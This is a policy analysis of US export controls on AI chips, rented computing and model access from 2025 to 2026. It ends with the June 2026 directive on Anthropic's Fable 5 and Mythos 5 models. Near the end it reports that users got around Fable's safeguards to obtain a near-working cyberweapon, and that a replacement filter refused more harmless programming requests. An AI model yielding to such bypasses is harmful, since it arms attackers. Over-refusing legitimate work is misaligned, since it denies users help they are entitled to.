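- **Close partners:** the United States and 18 others, including Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could buy chips almost without limit.
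- **Most other countries:** each could import chips with a combined TPP of 790 million between 2025 and 2027. Dividing by the H100's score gives about 50,000 H100s. India, Poland and the United Arab Emirates were in this tier.
- **Arms-embargoed countries and Macau:** BIS would refuse nearly all sales to this tier, which included China.

A company in a middle-tier country could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without those chips counting toward the national cap. Data-centre operators that passed a security review could apply for much larger quotas. Even so, the rule limited sales to friendly countries to control how many chips reached China. The Trump administration abandoned it in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply.

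By then the new administration had tightened the limits on China itself. On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell China the H20, or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed. This addressed the gap Nvidia had used in 2023, but through a private notice instead of a new public threshold. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, largely for H20 stock it could no longer sell.

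In July Nvidia applied to resume sales of its H20 chip to China and said officials had promised to grant the licences. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, objected that the H20 had "played a significant role" in the rise of companies like DeepSeek, according to the technology site Wccftech. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from selling such chips to China.

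Lawyers questioned whether the government could take that money. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for considering a licence application. Defenders of strict controls objected that if the H20 endangered national security, a payment to the Treasury did not reduce the danger.

### The January 2026 rule

President Trump went further in December 2025 and said he would allow sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, implemented this by moving some chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. A seller still needs a licence, and the bureau can refuse one even if the seller meets every condition.

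**Performance.** The chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples, and the MI325X's TPP is less than half a percent below the ceiling. The government seems to have chosen a limit that fit chips already on sale, unlike in 2023, when Nvidia designed a chip to fit the government's limit. Blackwell chips exceed both limits.

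**Volume.** The total TPP of a product sent to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to American customers for use in the United States since the product first went on sale there. If Nvidia had shipped two million H200s to American customers, it could send up to one million to China, even if Americans had since moved on to newer chips. The cap applies to each product separately, so AMD's sales do not use up Nvidia's allowance. Read literally, the cap also rules out another chip made only for China, because that chip would have no American sales.

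The seller must certify that the exports will not delay any order from an American customer or take up factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for users in the United States.

Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent American laboratory with no financial stake in the deal must confirm that the chips perform as the seller described. The laboratory may test a sample. This guards against a seller shipping a stronger chip than the one on the licence, but it can't show how the buyer will use the chips.

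**Customers.** The chips may not go to military or intelligence users, weapons programmes or companies on the Entity List, and the buyer may not give any of them remote access. The seller must describe how the buyer screens its own customers and secures its building, and must name any remote users located or headquartered in China, Russia or six other countries. A buyer that rents out computing power may not give model weights trained on the chips to users not named in the licence application, unless BIS agrees.

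The rule covers only exports from the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but direct shipments from there to China still face a presumption of denial, so the chips have to pass through the United States. When they arrive, they incur a 25 percent tariff that President Trump imposed by proclamation on advanced chips entering the country en route to foreign customers. The law firm Baker McKenzie interprets the rule and the tariff together as carrying out Trump's December promise to let Nvidia sell the chips in return for a quarter of the revenue. Because the government collects the money on an import, it can answer the constitutional objection better than it could for the 15 percent deal.

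The change doesn't apply to Chinese companies' data centres abroad. BIS still presumes it will deny a licence for H200s going to a Chinese company's site in Malaysia, though it might grant the same company one for a site in Beijing. A separate November 2026 rule deals with foreign data centres that rent chips to Chinese customers.

Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated that the change would cut the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. Those figures are consistent with comparing Nvidia's B300, which has a TPP of about 56,000, with the H20 before the change and the H200 after it. The H200 still needs a licence, however, so calling it "uncontrolled" is not quite accurate.

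### The arguments over the H200

BIS defends the rule as a way to allow some sales while protecting American supply. The volume cap and the certifications are meant to keep China's computing capacity from overtaking America's and to ensure that American customers get their chips first. Supporters of sales also argue, as Lutnick and Huang did for the H20, that selling chips keeps China dependent on American technology. The harm to American users may also be shrinking. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, Tang and Tran (2026) observe that American data centres were already retiring H200s as China gained permission to buy them.

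Opponents argue that the sales fill the gap that the controls created. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the cap would let Chinese companies buy just under one million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were likely to make in 2026. They also judge that the H200 generally has better software than Huawei's chips, works better in large clusters and does more computing for the same power.

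Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argues in *Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks at Hearing on Winning the AI Arms* (2026) that AI helps to improve other AI, so a country that gets ahead finds it easier to get further ahead. If so, chips sold now would matter more than the same number sold later. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) reports that the expert witnesses at that January hearing did not expect China to overtake the United States soon, but all warned that wider access to American chips could greatly help China's AI and military programmes.

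The rule is also hard to enforce because it relies on a seller in America to vouch for a buyer in China, where US officials can do little to check. Tang and Tran point out that a buyer can move chips after they arrive or hide the real user behind a shell company, and that China's policy of combining civilian and military research makes "civilian use" hard to define. BIS says it will routinely confirm parts of the certifications, but it can inspect a seller's American sales records much more easily than a server room in China.

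Stricter checks could also defeat the goal of keeping China dependent on American technology. If American sellers have to report more about who uses their chips, Beijing has more reason to see those chips as an intelligence risk and favour Chinese ones. Tang and Tran expect China to use the H200 only until it can make enough chips of its own. They conclude that the sales help Chinese developers in the short term without keeping them on American technology in the long term.

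That criticism is persuasive on dependence, since neither the rule nor the sales have weakened Beijing's drive to develop its own chips. The argument about quantity holds only if the chips reach China, and most have not.

### Licences and deliveries so far

On 19 November 2026 Mast's committee published unusually detailed licensing data. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that companies asked to ship more than 3.4 million advanced Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and that the Commerce Department approved 879,000. If all the approved chips were H200s, their combined TPP would be nearly 18 times what the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed a country like India over three years, before any special quotas.

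The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. The Pentagon lists all four as companies with ties to China's military. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called it "astonishing" that they received over 30 percent of the chips and doubted that Commerce had seriously reviewed the security risks. His percentage is right for the chips licensed, but not necessarily for the chips delivered. The Pentagon's list is separate from the Entity List and from BIS's definition of a military user, so being on it does not automatically rule out a licence.

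The Commerce Department replied that the January rule imposes significant extra security requirements. However, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler had pressed his staff to speed up H200 approvals, according to three people with knowledge of the matter cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

Far fewer chips have reached Chinese data centres. In July Kessler told Congress that "very few" H200s had shipped to China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and Tencent received the first deliveries by late August. By early November several large Chinese internet companies had about 10,000 chips each, while some 600,000 more sat in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong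 as China withholds import approval* (2026).

Nvidia then stopped shipping. Colette Kress, who became interim chief executive when Huang resigned that month, said on 17 November that the company had no plans for more deliveries but gave no reason, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October.

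These figures are hard to reconcile. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy about 80,000 chips, while the 600,000 reported in Hong Kong would cost $18 billion. Nvidia may have recorded some of those sales in other quarters or not yet counted them as sales, or the anonymous sources may have overestimated the stockpile. Mainland China is probably using tens of thousands of H200s that arrived through official channels, plus an unknown number that arrived by indirect routes.

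Chinese buyers want more chips. An eight-chip H200 server cost over 6 million yuan on the mainland by the end of October, about three times its price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a weaker chip that complies with the export rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. These orders show a limit of TPP thresholds, which restrict how powerful each chip can be but not how many weaker chips a company can buy. Seven H20s can match one H200 in total TPP, though they use more space and power and are harder to use together for training.

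The AI Overwatch Act, which Feith supports, would ban sales of Blackwell chips to China. In January the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a version with a two-year ban (Axios, *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee*, 2026). By 4 December House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach the bill, with a ban of at least 18 months, to the defence act that Congress passes every year (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026).

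## Rented computing and diverted chips

The limits on chip sales restrict which chips may enter China, but a Chinese developer can use chips located elsewhere. Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import an H100 could rent one in Malaysia without breaking American law. Other restricted chips entered China in breach of the rules. Both gaps weaken a strategy of delay, but BIS has to regulate data centres' customers to control rented chips, whereas it has to know where chips are to stop diversion.

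### Why renting was not exporting

In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that selling computing capacity over a network was not subject to the export regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains the reasoning. An export happens when goods, software or technology reach someone abroad, but a cloud customer sends in data and gets back results while the chips stay where they are. BIS therefore saw no export as long as the customer could not download the software and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

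Renting access to chips mattered much more once the chips became hard to buy. *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, describes how iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition company, rented access to Nvidia's A100 through third parties. By 2026 Tang and Tran considered the cloud a "path of least resistance" for companies that could not import the best chips.

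Renting chips to Chinese developers is nearly as bad as selling them if the goal is to delay China, because a developer can train a model in Malaysia and then download the weights to Beijing. The case against renting is less clear if the goal is to make China depend on American technology, because a cloud provider can cut off a customer within hours, while the US government cannot switch off chips that a Chinese company already owns.

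### The May 2026 guidance

BIS had closed a related gap in November 2023. From then on, exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau, even if the chips were going elsewhere.

In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule moved the 2023 requirement for the most powerful chips into a new worldwide licensing scheme. Four months later, BIS said it would not enforce that scheme, and exporters asked whether the 2023 requirement had lapsed too. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, said it had not. The requirement was older than the Diffusion Rule, so the promise not to enforce that rule covered only chips for buyers not subject to the 2023 requirement.

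The guidance let genuine data-centre operators keep using and servicing the chips they already had, "until further notice". It did not address a Malaysian company that bought chips for itself and rented them to Chinese customers.

### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed that arrangement in an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. An interim final rule applies while the public comments on it, and the comment period for this one runs until 19 January 2027. BIS says it wants to align protections for remote access with the existing limits on shipping chips.

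The rule controls the chips that data centres need to rent out computing, but does not redefine renting as an export. A company now needs a licence to export covered chips or servers, re-export them from one foreign country to another, or transfer them within a foreign country, if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies from China, Macau or the other arms-embargoed countries. Wiley concludes that the 2009 position still applies, but much more narrowly.

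The export regulations define knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer knowledge when a company deliberately avoids finding out. A server maker that sells to a data centre therefore can't protect itself by never asking who the tenants are. But a seller who makes reasonable enquiries and gets false answers may not have the knowledge that triggers the requirement, so the rule depends a good deal on the operators' honesty.

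The rule treats compute as significant above an aggregate total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million. TPP is the measure of chip speed that BIS uses in its sales limits. The rule adds up the compute a data centre provides to all covered companies, so two Chinese tenants with 400 H100s each would together exceed the threshold.

**Linked data centres.** According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold also applies to the combined computing of several sites if their operator has networked them to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one. The firm advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. It also suggests that companies send BIS comments on the threshold and on how the rule counts linked sites together.

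**Changes of use.** Suppose a Malaysian operator imports 2,000 H100s for local customers and a year later wants to lease 1,000 of them to a company from Shenzhen. Because the lease would provide about 15.8 million TPP, the operator would need a licence for it, even if the original sale was proper. Someone who had no part in that sale can also need one.

Data centres that already provided significant compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". That wording suggests that BIS's leverage comes from its control over future exports. It has little direct control over a chip that has been in Johor since 2024, but an operator who wants next year's chips has a strong reason to comply.

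The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, regardless of who rents the data centre. BIS cites the risk of diversion. Buyers with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent can qualify for an exclusion if the exporter reports the transaction. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Johor more easily than a Malaysian company can. The exclusion does not cover the separate control on serving Chinese customers, which applies worldwide.

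The rule also covers chips that Chinese or other foreign companies design and outside factories make. Those factories must presume that certain advanced chips are restricted data-centre chips, and the rule leaves designers without approved or authorised status fewer ways to overcome that presumption. It also repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the BIS rule covered in Stan (2026), *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. A Council on Foreign Relations fellow quoted in the article had never before seen a BIS rule written outside BIS. BIS will still have to handle many of the practical questions because it processes the licences.

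### What 12 million TPP can do

An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so 758 of them come to 11,994,592, just under the threshold, and one more would exceed it. Newer chips reach it in much smaller numbers:

| Chip | TPP | Most chips within the threshold | Equivalent in eight-chip servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | 2,403 | about 300 |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,824 | 758 | about 95 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 333 | about 42 |
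| Nvidia B300 | about 56,000 | about 214 | about 27 |

DeepSeek reported that the full training of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same computing speed as H100s. At that rate, 758 H100s would need 3,678 hours, or about five months. DeepSeek's figure leaves out its earlier experiments, and a smaller cluster might be more or less efficient. Even so, a company could train a model that would have been near the frontier two years ago without exceeding the limit.

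Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, took 30.84 million H100-hours. The same 758 chips would need more than four and a half years to train it, and by then the model would be long out of date. The largest training runs of 2026 are bigger still. The threshold therefore keeps new frontier models out of reach but still allows training smaller models, running experiments and retraining models others have built.

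Running a finished model such as DeepSeek V3 requires enough memory to hold its 671 billion weights, which take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each. An eight-chip H200 server has 1,128 gigabytes, so 758 H200s could run 94 copies at once, each serving many users. That would support a substantial commercial service, though not one for hundreds of millions of people.

The threshold applies to each data centre or linked group and does not cap the total a Chinese company can rent worldwide. Scattered clusters are of limited use for training one large model but work fairly well for serving customers. As written, the rule therefore restricts training models more than running them, much like the 2022 limits on chip sales.

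It also fits oddly with the licences for H200s. The Commerce Department approved 75,000 of those chips for Alibaba in China, about 99 times what a foreign data centre may provide to Chinese customers without a licence. The department could reply that the approved chips come with conditions on who uses them, and that the data centre can apply for a licence too. But if the government's main aim were to keep compute from Chinese developers, it would probably not be stricter about chips in Malaysia than about chips in China.

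### Estimates of diverted chips

Nobody outside the trade knows how many restricted chips have reached China illegally. In 2025 Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips there in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because there was little evidence.

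The research firm SemiAnalysis has a much higher figure. Its data show that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China, according to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026). An eight-chip H100 server draws up to about 10.2 kilowatts, so 1.5 gigawatts could power roughly 1.2 million H100s, before allowing for cooling. If the chips were newer models, there would be fewer of them but more computing power in total. Either way, diversion would have supplied China with far more American computing power than the H200s delivered under licence.

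The firm starts from supply-chain records in which more chips leave the countries that make them than data centres outside China appear to have installed. It keeps most of that evidence private but cites public trade statistics in support. The value of the servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value Taiwan reports exporting to China.

Nanos and colleagues note that much of this gap has an innocent explanation. Taiwan records a shipment's destination, while China records the country where the goods were made. If a Taiwanese server goes to Malaysia and later to China, Taiwan counts it as an export to Malaysia and China counts it as an import from Taiwan. The trade category also includes ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China. The ratio of 75 therefore shows that many servers reach China indirectly, but not that the route is illegal or that the servers contain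 restricted chips.

Nanos and colleagues' better evidence is the average price of servers shipped from Indonesia and Malaysia. Dividing the value of the shipments by the number of units gives $350,000 to $450,000, far more than ordinary servers cost, and the average rose sharply in 2026. It is also higher than the average for servers going to the United States, which they take as a sign that AI machines make up a larger share of the trade to China. This is fairly persuasive evidence about the kind of machine involved, but a customs record doesn't show which chip is inside or whether its seller had a licence, and errors in the number of units would distort the average.

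The public figures also cover only part of the total. Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of such trade in 2026. At $400,000 each, that would buy 27,500 servers, or 220,000 chips if every server had eight. Those chips would draw about 280 megawatts, less than a fifth of 1.5 gigawatts. The rest must come from earlier years, from routes the statistics miss, or from the firm's private sources. Nanos and colleagues believe the largest source is the United States, through re-exports, but they publish little evidence for this.

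SemiAnalysis sells investors and companies its data on chip shipments, which gives it reason both to be accurate and to advertise a striking finding. Its number is worth taking seriously as an informed estimate, but it is too uncertain to use as a measurement of Chinese computing power.

### Prosecutions and the Megaspeed investigation

Court cases prove that diversion happens but are weak evidence of its scale. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. A Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty. At $30,000 a chip, $160 million buys about 5,300 chips, a small fraction of the think tank's median estimate. Either investigators catch very little of the trade or the estimates are too high, and the cases alone aren't enough to tell which.

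Nvidia long played the problem down. According to Faisal, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China. Huang had resigned the month before but had returned by the time of the hearing.

The case that brought Huang there concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that bought Nvidia chips for data centres in the region. Its business shows how closely renting and diversion can be connected, since an investigator has to find out both where the chips are and who is using them. Nvidia said in 2025 that, after its own inquiry, it had no reason to believe the chips had been diverted. The US government has since blacklisted Megaspeed.

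*US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the scrutiny grew after revelations of an affair between Huang and a former Megaspeed executive. US officials accuse the executive of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies, and Huang told Congress that he had shared no sensitive information. The Information connects the relationship to more than $7 billion of Nvidia chip sales to China. These remain allegations and press reports, and a sale connected to China is not necessarily illegal.

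*Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor. Under the 2009 opinion, the legality of this arrangement could depend largely on whether Alibaba rented time on the chips or in effect acquired them. BIS now takes a stricter view of such arrangements. Morrison Foerster calls the November rule's statements about the legal status of earlier deployments "contestable". Operators who relied on the 2009 opinion may have to defend contracts they thought were lawful when they signed them.

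### The effect on data centres in South-east Asia

Malaysia has the most to lose. It has attracted nearly $100 billion in data-centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). In *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, Mustaffa (2026) puts data-centre and cloud investment at 123.5 billion ringgit in the first nine months of 2026, and considers projects that rely on demand from Chinese companies the most exposed.

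Lenders had started to pull back before the rule came out, because of the smuggling investigations and the prospect of new controls. On 13 November, Teoh reported in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (2026) that banks had halted about half of all financing deals for upcoming data centres in Malaysia. On 17 November, the day after BIS filed the rule, shares in one contractor, MN Holdings, fell by as much as 19 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026).

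Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four South-east Asian countries, and that Dell and Supermicro told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order. Some operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips. If those reports are right, companies went well beyond the rule, which requires a licence but does not halt sales. Bateman feared that private firms would cut more ties than Washington intended, and that seems to have happened here within three weeks, though shipments may resume once licences arrive.

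Malaysia's government told data centres to follow the American rules and, on 24 November, advised them not to host, lease space to or serve seven companies on the US blacklist, including Megaspeed, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026). But compliance may not protect the country's data centre industry. South-east Asia had drawn billions of dollars in pledges from both American and Chinese technology companies (Wen, *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test*, 2026), and the new rule makes it harder to serve both.

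China objected more strongly, and its Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). From Beijing's standpoint, Washington is claiming authority over a contract between a Chinese customer and a Malaysian data-center operator because the data center uses American chips.

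### The bills in Congress

An agency can withdraw its own rules, as BIS did with the AI Diffusion Rule. Two bills would give the new controls a firmer legal basis.

The Remote Access Security Act passed the House of Representatives on 12 January 2026. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains that it would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled items over the internet, as well as the movement of those items. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* lists Republicans David McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons as sponsors of the Senate version.

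The difference matters most inside the United States. The November rule applies to exports and to transfers in foreign countries, so it does not cover chips that never leave the United States. Nanos and colleagues note that a Chinese company may legally build a data centre there and use it from abroad. The House bill would give BIS authority over such access. Tang and Tran expect the bill to require stricter identity checks on cloud customers, which would burden American providers as well as foreign ones.

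The Chip Security Act is aimed at diversion. According to Faisal, it would require the Commerce Department to order checks on advanced chips after export, either by tracking their location or by monitoring inventories. A chip's location can be checked by timing its signed reply to a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives 10 milliseconds after the request must come from within about 1,000 kilometres. This can show that a chip is still near Singapore and not in Beijing, but not who is using it remotely, so tracking would not replace controls on renting.

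On 30 November, Nvidia said that smaller cloud companies outside the United States would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits.

Congress has put these measures in the annual defence bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December, and it includes chip-tracking requirements. The former official Chris McGuire, cited by Shepardson and Freifeld, says it would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. The House could vote within days of the release, but neither measure had become law by then. Chow (2026) reported in July that Beijing had called the plan to put the chip measures in the defence bill a threat to global supply chains.

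## Licences and access limits on the models themselves

Limits on chips and rented computing make it harder for Chinese developers to build models, but they don't restrict access to models that American companies have already built. A government can restrict that access by controlling who receives the weights, who uses the model through an API, or when the developer releases it. A developer can later withdraw API access, but it can't take back weights it has shared. Delaying a release denies China the model only temporarily, but it gives early users time, for instance to repair software before attackers can examine it with the same model.

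Export law suits model weights best because they are a file that someone can send abroad. But BIS never enforced the one control it wrote for weights, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department instead used a private letter to cut off API access.

### The control on weights, 4E091

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Control List. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), the entry covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations (single calculations, such as a multiplication).

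Researchers usually estimate a model's training operations as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens in the training data. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

or 38 percent of the threshold. At the efficiency Meta achieved, a model at the threshold would need about 81 million H100-hours, or seven months on 16,000 H100s. DeepSeek V3 uses only 37 billion of its weights for each token, and its training comes to about 3 percent of the threshold. DeepSeek reported that V3 matched or beat the Llama model on most tests, so a limit on training compute is a rather rough guide to what a model can do.

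A developer needed a licence to send covered weights almost anywhere outside the United States. By default, BIS would deny licences for companies headquartered outside the United States and its 18 close partners. Companies from the partner countries could receive weights without a licence if they stored them in a secure facility. The control also applied to weights produced abroad on American chips. If an American cloud company rented computing to the US subsidiary of a Chinese firm for a training run this large, it had to ask whether the customer planned to take the weights out of the country.

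BIS exempted published weights from the control, along with any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, since it makes little sense to restrict a model weaker than one a rival can download. But this meant that each stronger open-weight model, including a Chinese one, could exempt more American models.

The Diffusion Rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations after BIS promised in May 2025 not to enforce it, according to the law firm Pillsbury, though many accounts treat that promise as the end of 4E091. BIS sent the White House a rule to rescind parts of the Diffusion Rule in February 2026 but withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In May 2026, responding to a request from Senator Elizabeth Warren, the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that the promise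 not to enforce was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to submit their rules to Congress.

BIS finally removed 4E091 on 19 November 2026, in the same rule that restricted chips for data centres with Chinese customers. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS noted that the Diffusion Rule had "never been enforced". No entry on the control list now names model weights. BIS could still require a licence for a particular recipient or by private letter, but closed weights stay out of China mainly because developers secure them and have a commercial interest in keeping them secret.

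### The June 2026 directive

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Partly in response, President Trump issued an order on 2 June inviting developers to show the government certain models before release. The order states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

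A week later Anthropic released two versions of one new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a licence before exporting either model or releasing it to any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). Commerce had often used such letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese customers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

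Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over what the company considered a narrow flaw.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter exempting certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but keeping the requirement for Fable 5. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first. This order made sense because officials could vet a short list of organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, while nobody could vet Fable's users.

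Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and fix them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if Anthropic fell short or circumstances changed.

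Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes further commitments, including giving the government earlier access to major new models and setting aside a share of the company's computing power for government testing. The company had also trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, though the filter also refused harmless programming requests more often.

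### Whether using a model is an export

Bloomberg published the June 12 letter four days after Anthropic received it. Commerce relied on two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Under either provision, Commerce has to show that Anthropic was exporting or releasing something the regulations cover.

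A Fable customer sends a prompt and gets back an answer without seeing the weights or the code. That is not an export under the reasoning BIS had long applied to rented computing. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS opinions to that effect, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, all still on the BIS website. BIS also wrote in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology alone does not count as releasing it.

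Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* expects Commerce to respond that access gives away part of the model, because a rival can train its own model on Fable's answers, a technique called distillation. The essay counters that software companies may give foreigners in the United States object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, without making a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, it argues, the possibility of distillation should not make a chatbot's answers a controlled release.

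Commerce might have a stronger case if it regulated the models' answers. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the regulations define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which might cover instructions for a cyberattack. Because the user receives the answer, there would be no dispute about whether Anthropic had released it. But this theory supports controlling only dangerous answers, and most of Fable's answers have nothing to do with hacking. To justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate dangerous answers from the rest. The letter also named the models, not their outputs, and identified no controlled item that those outputs would help to develop.

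The military-intelligence provision has a different weakness. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual reason to worry about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for using a provision about named countries to restrict every foreigner. Commerce could reply that a Chinese agency can open an account anywhere. Commerce used similar reasoning for chips in November, when it required licences for Malaysia and four other countries because of the risk of diversion, but in that case it named the countries and published its reason.

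Critics also argue that BIS probably lacked the power to regulate remote use in June, because the House seemed to think the Remote Access Security Act was needed to grant it. This argument is weaker than it looks, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to settle a doubt, and courts give little weight to a later Congress's view of what an earlier law meant. The old BIS opinions are better evidence, although an agency can change its interpretation.

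Such a letter is hard to challenge in court because the 2018 act exempts export control decisions from the usual statute on judicial review of agencies. A company generally has to argue that officials exceeded their legal powers or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, an American legal-software company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the directive, according to The Next Web (2026). It disputed Commerce's authority under the 2018 act and argued that Fable and its answers were "informational materials", which the separate sanctions law protects.

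Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, so the court never decided the question. One of Legion's lawyers, quoted by her firm Spencer Fane, said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". BIS's November rule on data centres did not settle the question either, because it did not change the definition of an export.

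### The government's reasons and the case that it singled out Anthropic

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest public defence of the directive. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that users could get around Fable's safeguards and obtain something close to a working cyberweapon. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls as a last resort when Anthropic refused.

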